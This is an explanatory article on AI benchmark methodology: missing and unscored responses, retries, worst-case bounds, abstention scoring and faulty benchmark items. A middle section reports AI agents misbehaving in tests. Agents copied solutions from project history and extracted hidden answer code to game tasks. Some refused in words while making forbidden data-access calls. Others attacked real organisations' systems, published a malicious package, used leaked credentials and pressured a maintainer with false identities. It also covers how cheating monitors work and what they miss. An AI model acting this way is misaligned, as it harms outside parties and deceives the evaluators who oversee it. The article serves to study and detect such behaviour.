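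Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. They are missing at random if the chance is equal within groups that the analyst can observe. For example, the scale may fail more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, but the analyst knows which surface was used and the failures on each are random. Data are missing not at random if the chance also depends on something unobserved, such as the missing value itself. For example, the scale may fail more often under heavy objects.

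Responses lost to a short server outage that affects requests regardless of their content are close to missing completely at random. If a provider fails more often on long prompts, the lost responses may be missing at random, as long as the harness stores the length of each prompt. When a model runs out of tokens because it cannot find a solution, its answer is missing not at random, since it would probably have been wrong.

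The best way to count missing responses depends on what kind they are. Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 history questions and 50 of 100 physics questions correctly, or 70% overall, but the test harness loses 40 of the physics replies.

| Lost physics replies | Drop them | Drop them and average the two subjects | Count them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 40 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
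| 40 that would have been wrong | 87.5% | 86.7% | 70.0% |

If the losses are random within physics, averaging the two subjects gives the true score, because it restores physics to its full weight. If the harness lost only wrong answers, counting them as wrong gives the true score, and the subject average is almost 17 points too high. A tester who sees 50 right answers among 60 physics replies cannot tell from these numbers whether the model is good at physics or the harness lost wrong answers. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that analysts cannot tell from the data whether values are missing at random, because they would need the missing values to check. Analysts have to argue for the assumption from what they know about why the values are missing.

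A tester can, however, find evidence that failures are not completely random by comparing failure rates between conditions. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation influence a model's judgments. Of the 84,088 replies, 7.09% contained no readable yes or no, and this failure rate differed between conditions by far more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻²⁰). Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of the failures.

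Most causes of unscored replies depend on the question. Hard problems lead to long reasoning, which uses up the token or time limit, and safety filters react to particular subjects. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates all three kinds of gap, lists safety refusals as a cause of completely random gaps. It also mentions questions that trigger safety mechanisms as a cause of non-random gaps, and this second classification fits refusals better.

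The comparison with surveys is also limited. Rubin's theory concerns values that exist but that the analyst does not have, such as a reply that a server lost. The harness does record a refusal, so treating it as a missing value makes sense only if the tester wants to know what the model would have answered under other conditions.

### Worst-case bounds

If the cause of the gaps is unknown, a tester can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. With k right answers and u unscored responses on n items, the score must lie between

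k / n and (k + u) / n.

A lower bound on the score counts every unscored response as wrong, and an upper bound counts every one as right. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach to missing data in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). When the score is the share of responses that are correct, the gap between the bounds equals the share that are unscored.

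For the two models in the example, the bounds are 60% to 70% for A and 61% to 62% for B, so A could be anywhere from nine points ahead to two points behind. A is certain to lead if at least five of its 20 missing answers would have been right, which is the average result of guessing among four options. B leads if at most one would have been right. The bounds do not include chance error from the choice of questions. A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point lead would not be enough to show greater general ability, even if no answers were missing.

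*Semantic Apertures* (2026), which tests models on images, applies this formula only when a technical failure leaves no response, and counts invalid responses as wrong in both bounds. A GPT model with one missing response on 500 images scored between 51.4% and 51.6%, so the missing response made little difference to its score.

Bounds can also show that dropping responses gives an impossible result. In one part of *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about preferences, 185 of 8,640 replies hit the token limit. Accuracy was 83.5% with these replies counted as wrong, 85.3% with them dropped, and 85.6% with them all counted as correct. The tasks also formed 1,440 groups of six, and the model solved all six tasks in 502 groups. Dropping the 144 groups with a cut-off reply gives a success rate of 38.7% (502 of 1,296). But only 24 of those 144 groups had no error among their completed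 replies, so the model could have solved at most 526 of the 1,440 groups, or 36.5%.

The same counts show that the cut-offs were not random. A group with a missing reply has fewer chances to contain an error, so if the cut-offs were random, at least about 38.7% of the incomplete groups should have had no errors. Only 16.7% had none, so the model ran out of tokens mainly in groups where it also failed other tasks.

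When comparing conditions, researchers can replace each unreadable response with the value that would most increase the difference, and then with the one that would most reduce it. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) did this in a study of housing recommendations, where 3.1% of 6,840 calls returned nothing readable. For one model, the failure rate was 4.74% when the prompt gave no clue to the user's identity and 2.37% with one of the names. The study had found no effect of identity, and such uneven failure rates could have hidden one. But even the most extreme replacements changed the difference in rent by only about $140, compared with a separate effect of $700 the study reports.

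When many replies are missing, the bounds may be too wide to support a conclusion. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, lost 28.0% of the calls in parts of one experiment. The experiment's main result was a reduction in failure rate between two conditions. Dropping the missing calls gave a reduction of 72.9%, and counting them as wrong gave 55.5%. Giving more weight to replies that resembled the missing ones also gave 72.9%, but this correction works only if the calls are missing at random. With a moderate departure from that assumption, the possible reduction ranged from 12.3% to 77.8%.

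*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. A tester can narrow the bounds by adding and defending an assumption. For example, if model A would do no better on its unscored items than on its scored ones, its upper bound falls from 70% to 66.7%.

### Retrying until a reply parses

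Retries can fill gaps, but they can also inflate a score. Suppose that on every attempt a model gives a right answer with probability r, a wrong one with probability w, and an unreadable one otherwise. If the harness repeats the request until it can read the reply, the expected score is

r / (r + w).

Suppose that on each attempt a model gives a right answer 45% of the time, a wrong answer 25% of the time and an unreadable reply the other 30%. It scores 45% with one attempt per question, but 64.3% if unreadable replies are retried until one is readable. A competitor that is right 60% of the time and always readable scores 60% under both policies, so the retries reverse the ranking. If a faulty server caused the unreadable replies, 64.3% is the better estimate of what the model can do. If the model caused them by ignoring the format or reasoning for too long, the retries hide a weakness and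 give it more attempts than its competitor.

An astronomy study, *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026), allows retries after technical errors but not after malformed replies. Retrying malformed replies, it argues, would make the test measure a strategy for selecting replies as well as the model's first decision. The study classes timeouts as technical errors, which is reasonable for a stalled connection. But a model that reasons too long on hard questions can also cause a timeout, and retrying would then favor its shorter attempts.

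*UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random samples, discards every invalid reply and retries up to five times. In one category, Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on none. *UnpredictaBench* states that the retries do not bias its measures because only valid samples enter them. This is true if the measures are meant to describe only the valid samples. But the invalid replies include values outside the permitted range, which are errors in the distribution being tested. If a model simulating a die returned 7 in a fifth of its throws and the numbers 1 to 6 equally often in the rest, discarding the sevens would make the die look fair. *UnpredictaBench* publishes the retry rates, so readers can see how much selection took place.

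### What 50 repositories do with failed runs

Readers cannot compute bounds or compare policies unless a report gives the number of unscored responses. To learn what harnesses do with failed runs, Masters and colleagues selected 50 code repositories from several categories, including general harnesses, agent benchmarks and programs for training models. Each had to be under active maintenance and to compute a publishable result itself. In April 2026, they fixed one version of each and searched its code for seven patterns of silent loss:

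- An error in the scoring function becomes a zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure.
- A training program discards a whole group of runs because they all received the same score.
- The program saves results only when it finishes normally, so an interrupted run leaves no record.
- The average covers only the runs that reached the scoring step.
- An error in one turn deletes a whole conversation, including the turns that worked.
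- An unreadable verdict from a judge model becomes a fixed score.
- A new training set keeps only the runs that a biased harness marked as correct.

They then rated the repositories from 0 (all failures appear beside the score) to 3 (a hidden failure changes the published number). Eleven entries received a 3, thirty-one received a 2, nine received a 1 and none received a 0. There are 51 entries because OpenAI's simple-evals appears twice, once for SimpleQA and once for its other tests.

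The repositories also apply different policies. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, averages over only the tasks that reached the scoring step. The benchmark for aider, a programming tool, counts crashed runs as failures. Lighteval, another harness, gives an empty reply zero even if a content filter caused it. Each policy may be defensible for some purpose, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which policy was used.

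The way missing solutions are counted changes the gap between two submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Both used the same version of GPT-4o, one in a scaffold called SWE-agent and the other in one called Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. The gap narrows because excluding them raises SWE-agent's score by a ninth of its value and Agentless's by less than a hundredth. Counting them as failures is better for someone who wants software repaired, because a missing solution repairs nothing. The smaller gap reflects the quality of the submitted solutions.

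The audit does not show how many published scores are wrong. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately rather than at random, and several of the patterns concern training more than testing. They also propose a remedy, rollout cards, which their software ERGON can produce. Each card contains the full record of the runs, the rules used to score them, and a list of what each score leaves out. This gives them an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but they cite the relevant lines of code for each finding, so others can check the ratings.

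### When a model says it does not know

If an abstention counts as wrong, a model loses nothing by guessing. The SimpleQA code in simple-evals instead reports accuracy among attempted questions, which is the number of right answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. However, this measure can reward a model for abstaining. A model that attempts 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 right scores 90%, although it has answered only 9% of the test correctly. The code also treats an unreadable verdict from the judge as "not attempted", so a fault in the judge can be mistaken for an abstention by the tested model.

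The "hallucination rate" on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test is calculated only from the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model guessed instead of abstaining. The rate does not measure knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%.

The measures can rank models differently, as two invented examples show. On 1,000 questions, model C gets 500 right and 295 wrong and abstains on 205. Model D gets 400 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 576.

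| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among all questions | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Right answers among attempted questions | 62.9% | 94.3% |
| Guesses among questions not answered correctly | 59.0% | 4.0% |

A tester who needs a single score can give one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Model C scores 500 − 295c points and model D scores 400 − 24c, so D leads once c exceeds about 0.37. The penalty should reflect the harm that a wrong answer does in the intended use. Quiz questions and medical advice therefore need different penalties, and the same models may rank differently for each use.

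### A default rule and its exceptions

For an ordinary test of ability, the harness should keep every planned item in the denominator. Before the run, the tester sets a limit on retries for technical faults, and the harness resends the same request after each fault until it reaches that limit. Any response that still has no score counts as not correct. The report then gives the number of unscored responses for each model and cause, along with the score each model would have had if every response left unscored by a technical fault had been correct. Under this rule, a model can't raise its score by failing to answer, and readers can use the counts to work out how the score would have changed if the tester had dropped the unscored items or guessed their answers.

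If technical faults make two models' possible scores overlap, as they would for A and B if faults caused all their gaps, the tester should not rank the models before filling the gaps. Epoch AI normally fills such gaps for its public results. If a fault cannot be repaired and clearly has nothing to do with the questions, the tester can drop the affected items for every model, though removing whole items has its own risks.

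If a fault in the test's settings, such as a token limit that is too low, causes unexpected responses, testers should rerun every item on every model. Rerunning only the failed items would give some models a second chance. Unless the test measures formatting, testers should use a better extraction rule or a human reader to recover clear answers before counting the remaining responses as wrong.

Tests of refusal, opinion or caution need separate categories for refusals and abstentions, because these responses are part of what the tests measure. Replacing an unexpected response with a random guess is justified mainly for comparison with older scores that used this method, such as those on MMLU-Pro. When guesses are used, the report should also give the score without them.

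## When does a pass, a refusal or a misdeed not show what it seems to?

Test results can support a wrong conclusion even when the harness stores every reply, extracts every answer correctly and counts every failed run. The test environment may have given the model an opportunity or false information that the tester did not intend. Or the score may depend on one part of the record, such as the model's text, while the claim is about another, such as its actions. A better extraction rule does not help in these cases, because the record is already accurate. The tester has to find out whether the behaviour would persist without the fault, which usually takes a second run or a new analysis of the stored records.

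### Solutions in the project history

In each SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent has to make a change that programmers once made to a real software project, and hidden tests check its work. If the agent can read the project's later history, it can find the programmers' own solution there. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied the solution instead of solving the task. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis therefore replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve.

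The Decoder does not explain how anyone detected the copying. The submitted code is weak evidence, because an agent that solves a small task without copying can still write code identical to the original. The agent's commands are better evidence, since they show whether it opened the history before it wrote anything.

When DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the new ranking does not show how many passes the other agents had copied, because DeepSWE has different tasks and many of the old ones were faulty. To measure the copying, a tester would run the same agents on the same tasks without the later history and count the passes that disappear. Some would disappear by chance, so the tester would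 also need to repeat the original runs.

Programmers read the history every day, and an agent whose instructions permit it has done nothing wrong. But its pass is still weak evidence that it can write the solution itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, searches the full record of each run for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and flags possible cases. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cases identified by people to estimate how many it misses.

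The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the monitor flagged attempted cheating in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. These are minimum figures, because the monitor can miss cases. They also include failed attempts, so they do not show how much cheating would have raised the scores. For every capability result it publishes, AISI has people review the transcripts for cheating that could have inflated the result.

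Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers have to decide how to count runs in which the agent used a shortcut. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 through a forbidden shortcut and fails 30. It scores 50% if the 20 runs count as failures, 62.5% if they are excluded, and 70% if they count as passes. If the tester closes the shortcut and repeats the 20 tasks, and the agent solves eight of them, the score is 58%. Only this last figure measures what the agent can do without the shortcut, because the other three depend on an assumption about those 20 tasks.

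METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published all three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

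| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the confidence intervals do not account for this difference because each assumes its own counting rule is correct. Excluding the runs gave the least certain estimate because it left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as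 a result.

Counting cheating runs as failures is the best default if the instructions clearly forbade the shortcut, because the agent produced no valid solution and gains nothing by cheating. This can understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. A tester who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should therefore also publish the score with these runs counted as successes. Excluding the runs is the weakest of the three policies, because agents may look for shortcuts mainly on tasks they find hard, and dropping those tasks could inflate the score. If the instructions did not forbid the shortcut, the test is at fault, and the tester should repair the tasks and rerun them for every model.

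A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. AISI gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a misconfiguration. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. Its failure on that task does not measure its ability. The attempt is still evidence of how the model behaves when it is stuck, although one run cannot show how often it would do this. The monitor flagged cheating attempts by every model in the analysis, so the broken task does not explain cheating in general.

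### Refusing in words and calling the tool

Most tests of refusal look at what the model writes, but an agent can also act through its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as agents in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance. It used prompts meant to make the agents retrieve protected data with mock tools, and scored their text and tool calls separately. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had called the tools that query and export the data.

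Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published records and found that, of 4,855 replies whose text was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with forbidden tool calls. In 997 of these, the model visibly refused. The original study, by Cartagena and Teixeira, had already used the combination of a refusal and a forbidden call as its headline measure and reported how often it occurred for each model, although Masters and colleagues present their finding as something the study had not reported.

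The separate rates are more useful than the pooled 20.6%, because they vary widely and the pooled figure depends on the mix of models and prompts tested. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's text refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When the prompt contained safety instructions, Claude's rate was 1.0%.

These cases are harder to interpret because the harness scored the first message after the last tool call, so every scored refusal came after the forbidden call. A model may have fetched the data, recognised that they were protected and then withheld them. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of events does not always show what the model intended, but they argue that a single forbidden call is hard to explain as exploration. With safety instructions, 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one call. However, a model that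 looked once and then refused would leave the same record. The tool descriptions are better evidence against this innocent explanation, because they stated that the tools access sensitive data and so gave the models a reason not to look.

Whether a tester should score the text or the tool calls depends on the claim. The text shows whether the user received protected data in the reply, while the tool calls show whether the agent tried to access it. If the harness stored both, a tester who used the wrong one can rescore the results without running the models again. Of the 4,855 apparently safe replies, 3,853 remain safe when the tool calls are also scored.

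An absence of forbidden tool calls can also mislead, because an agent that does nothing makes none. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. That conclusion may undervalue the lead, since not using a tool is the right response to a request for forbidden data. To tell whether Claude is cautious or merely passive, one would need to know how often it completes permitted requests.

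Cartagena and Teixeira included permitted requests to check for false alarms. The harness recorded a forbidden call in 3.8% of these runs overall, and in 14.2% of those with DeepSeek V3.2. When asked to check one setting, DeepSeek retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. Some forbidden calls in the main test may therefore reflect careless tool use rather than willingness to carry out a harmful request.

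The neutral prompt may have caused some of the forbidden calls, because it told the models to use the available tools to help. Adding safety instructions raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. The wording of the prompt therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Even with these instructions, there were 219 cases in which a model refused but also made a forbidden call, and all six models did this at least once.

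### Cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection

False information about the environment can make a misdeed look worse than it was, or provide an excuse for it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden text. The prompt stated the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

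In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, a public site that Python programmers use to share and install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

The faulty setup gave the models access to real systems, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without it. The prompts asked for a break-in, did not specify which systems were in scope, and gave the models reason to think that whatever they found was part of a simulation. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is standard in these tests. In July, Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that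 judgment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and because they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. To test the first point, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions during the incident.

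This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output was real or simulated, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself and often did not. The copies also did not see the tester's false assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that assurance would have good reason to read ambiguous evidence differently, so it may explain part of the gap.

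Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts are closer to a test of whether the behaviour would persist without the fault. Anthropic restarted the model from a point just before it settled on the upload and changed the evidence it saw. With signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

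Reminders had a similar but short-lived effect. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the last message before its next action restricted it to the systems named in the task, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5's behaviour therefore persisted when the model had strong reasons to doubt that it was in a simulation, but not when it knew for certain that it was not. That supports the charge of recklessness, since an agent that thinks it may be attacking a real company should stop or check. It does not show that Mythos 5 would attack a system after being told plainly that the system was real. The experiments are also limited because they restarted the model partway through a run in which it had already left the test environment, and because language models graded most of the results.

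The other models behaved differently under the same fault. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model significantly less likely to proceed. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then stopped once it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

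A full replication would be the most direct test, but a safe one has to be a simulation, so it cannot easily distinguish a model that makes excuses from one that has correctly understood its situation. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true.

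Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test without this fault, in which AISI had deliberately given it access. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents in AISI's tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. This sort of behaviour therefore does not require an accidental connection. The tests differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show how much the false statement contributed to the earlier incidents.

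Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, and it has commissioned METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### Extra access in the Zero Energy test

A result can still be useful despite a setup error if the tester reports the error and adjusts the claim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

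Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) summarises AISI's disclosure that the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. AISI also states that it had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network.

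These details let readers work out which conclusions still hold. The runs show that both Astra models can get from a foothold to a full compromise of this network without human help, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. More runs with the same setup would not answer that question. Twelve successes in twelve runs already imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%, but only from the starting point the models had. The Astra models' advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected, provided all three had the same extra access.

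AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network, which will show directly whether the models still succeed without the error. Because AISI published without waiting for those results, people outside it can already learn what the models can do from a foothold. Defenders need this information, since they have to plan for attackers who have one.

AISI could still have made the error more prominent. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions the disabled safeguards but not the extra access. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the models broke in from outside. A setup error that changes what a result means should be reported alongside the result wherever the result appears, including the abstract.

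## How are faulty questions found, and how common are they?

A harness can work perfectly and still record a false failure because the question is faulty. The reference answer may be wrong, as in the olympiad problem whose answer key omitted the pair (9, 2). The wording may allow two answers when the key lists only one, or the hidden tests of a programming task may check for something the instructions never mention. Most benchmarks have too many items for experts to recheck them all, so auditors usually start with a signal that takes less work to obtain and use it to pick out suspicious items. The signal they choose determines which faults the audit can find and what its error rate means.

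### Expert review

The most direct method is to have someone who knows the subject check each question and its answer. Gema, Leang and colleagues did this for part of MMLU in 2024 and published the result as MMLU-Redux, which Molfese and colleagues later used to test answer extraction. Gema and Leang's paper, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reports errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Some errors were copying mistakes, where the original source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. Others are hard to trace because, according to the paper, MMLU's creators documented little of how they prepared the questions.

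Experts can also miss errors. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (*FrontierMath*, 2024) state that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human review, was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Errors were no more common among the 50 hardest problems (38%) than among the rest (43%).

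The 2024 estimate was probably low mainly because a reviewer who would need days to solve a problem independently tends to follow the author's solution instead, and can miss the author's mistake. By 2026, models could solve most of the problems, so a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key had become a useful warning. The problem set has also changed since 2024, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. A biased choice of problems does not explain the low estimate, because the 2024 subsample was random.

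Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All models score higher on the corrected version, and the rankings are similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest.

### When all the models reject the answer key

If several strong models choose the same answer and the key gives another, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder searched for such cases by running 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

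One of these questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key says that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports. The researchers could settle all but six of the cases. The key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them.

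Unanimous rejection by the 12 models was therefore a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the models unanimously rejected the original versions of only 34.

The overlap between the two lists allows a rough estimate of how many wrong keys neither method found. Suppose that the MMLU-Redux experts checked all 5,406 questions and that the two methods found errors independently. The models caught 34 of the experts' 85 errors, or 40%, so their 63 errors should be about 40% of all wrong keys. The total would then be

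85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158,

or 2.9% of the questions, compared with the 114 (2.1%) that at least one method found. The true total is probably higher, because an obvious mistake is more likely to appear on both lists.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of a faulty question when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to examine MMStar, a test for models that process images. On 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same and differed from the key. The study treats these questions only as candidates for review. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% when answers from different questions were paired at random.

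When all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the test is easy for the models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the models unanimously give the true answer to eight of those questions. If they also share a mistake on one of the 980 sound questions, eight of the nine disputed keys are wrong. On a harder test, they might share a mistake on 50 sound questions, and then only eight of the 58 disputed keys would be wrong.

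Agreement among answers can be misleading. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on more than half the questions in three medical tests, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical test, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Faulty answer keys may explain some of these cases if the study took the keys as correct. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Retrieved documents with counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones.

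### Flags from patterns of right and wrong answers

A question can also look suspicious when weaker models answer it correctly more often than stronger ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that designers of school and psychological tests have long used. The method needs only a table showing which models answered which questions correctly.

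The method rests on an assumption that most benchmark reports already make, namely that a model's total score sums up all that its answers reveal about its ability. Truong and colleagues prove that if this is true, and if a model's answers are independent of each other once its ability is fixed, then all the questions measure one underlying ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly then follows what statisticians call the Rasch model,

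P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the question's difficulty. On every question, this probability rises with ability. Models that do well on one question should therefore tend to do well on any other, and no two questions should have a negative correlation except by chance.

Three statistics can help identify faulty questions: a question's average correlation with the other questions, its correlation with the total score, and its scalability coefficient, which compares its association with the other questions to what chance would produce. If any of them is negative, better models tend to fail the question more often than weaker ones, and an expert should review it.

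One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, uses heavy slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

Reviewers checked the 50 questions with the most suspicious correlations in each of nine benchmarks. They included two licensed medical professionals for the medical tests, a native speaker for a Thai exam and one of AIR-Bench's authors. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) were faulty, but this rate applies only to the most suspicious questions, not to the whole benchmark. On GSM8K, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would contain four or five of them. Using the new flags, the reviewer found 16 more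 invalid questions that the revision had missed.

Some of the flagged questions were sound but had been graded wrongly. One GSM8K question has the answer $7, and HELM's grader rejected "$7.00". To find such cases faster, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions together with sample replies. People judged about 30 of the questions invalid, nearly all because of grading. The reported precision of 98% is hard to reconcile with so few cases, since one false alarm and 30 correct flags would give 97%. The figure may instead describe how often o1 and the human reviewers agreed over all 100 questions.

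The method's weak point is its assumption that a test measures a single ability. If a test measures two skills and a question rewards one at the expense of the other, the question's correlations can be negative although nothing is wrong with it. The method can also miss a completely wrong answer key if every model fails the question, because results that do not vary have no correlation with anything. The flags are less reliable when the models are few or similar. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is more than most testers can run.

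### Agents that run the task

Reading a task designed for agents is often not enough to check it, because the fault may lie in a software package that has changed since the benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore used agents that can run the task. One agent collects the task files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. A second looks for defects and proposes a repair. A third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution to see whether it still passes. The agents can only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decide which to accept.

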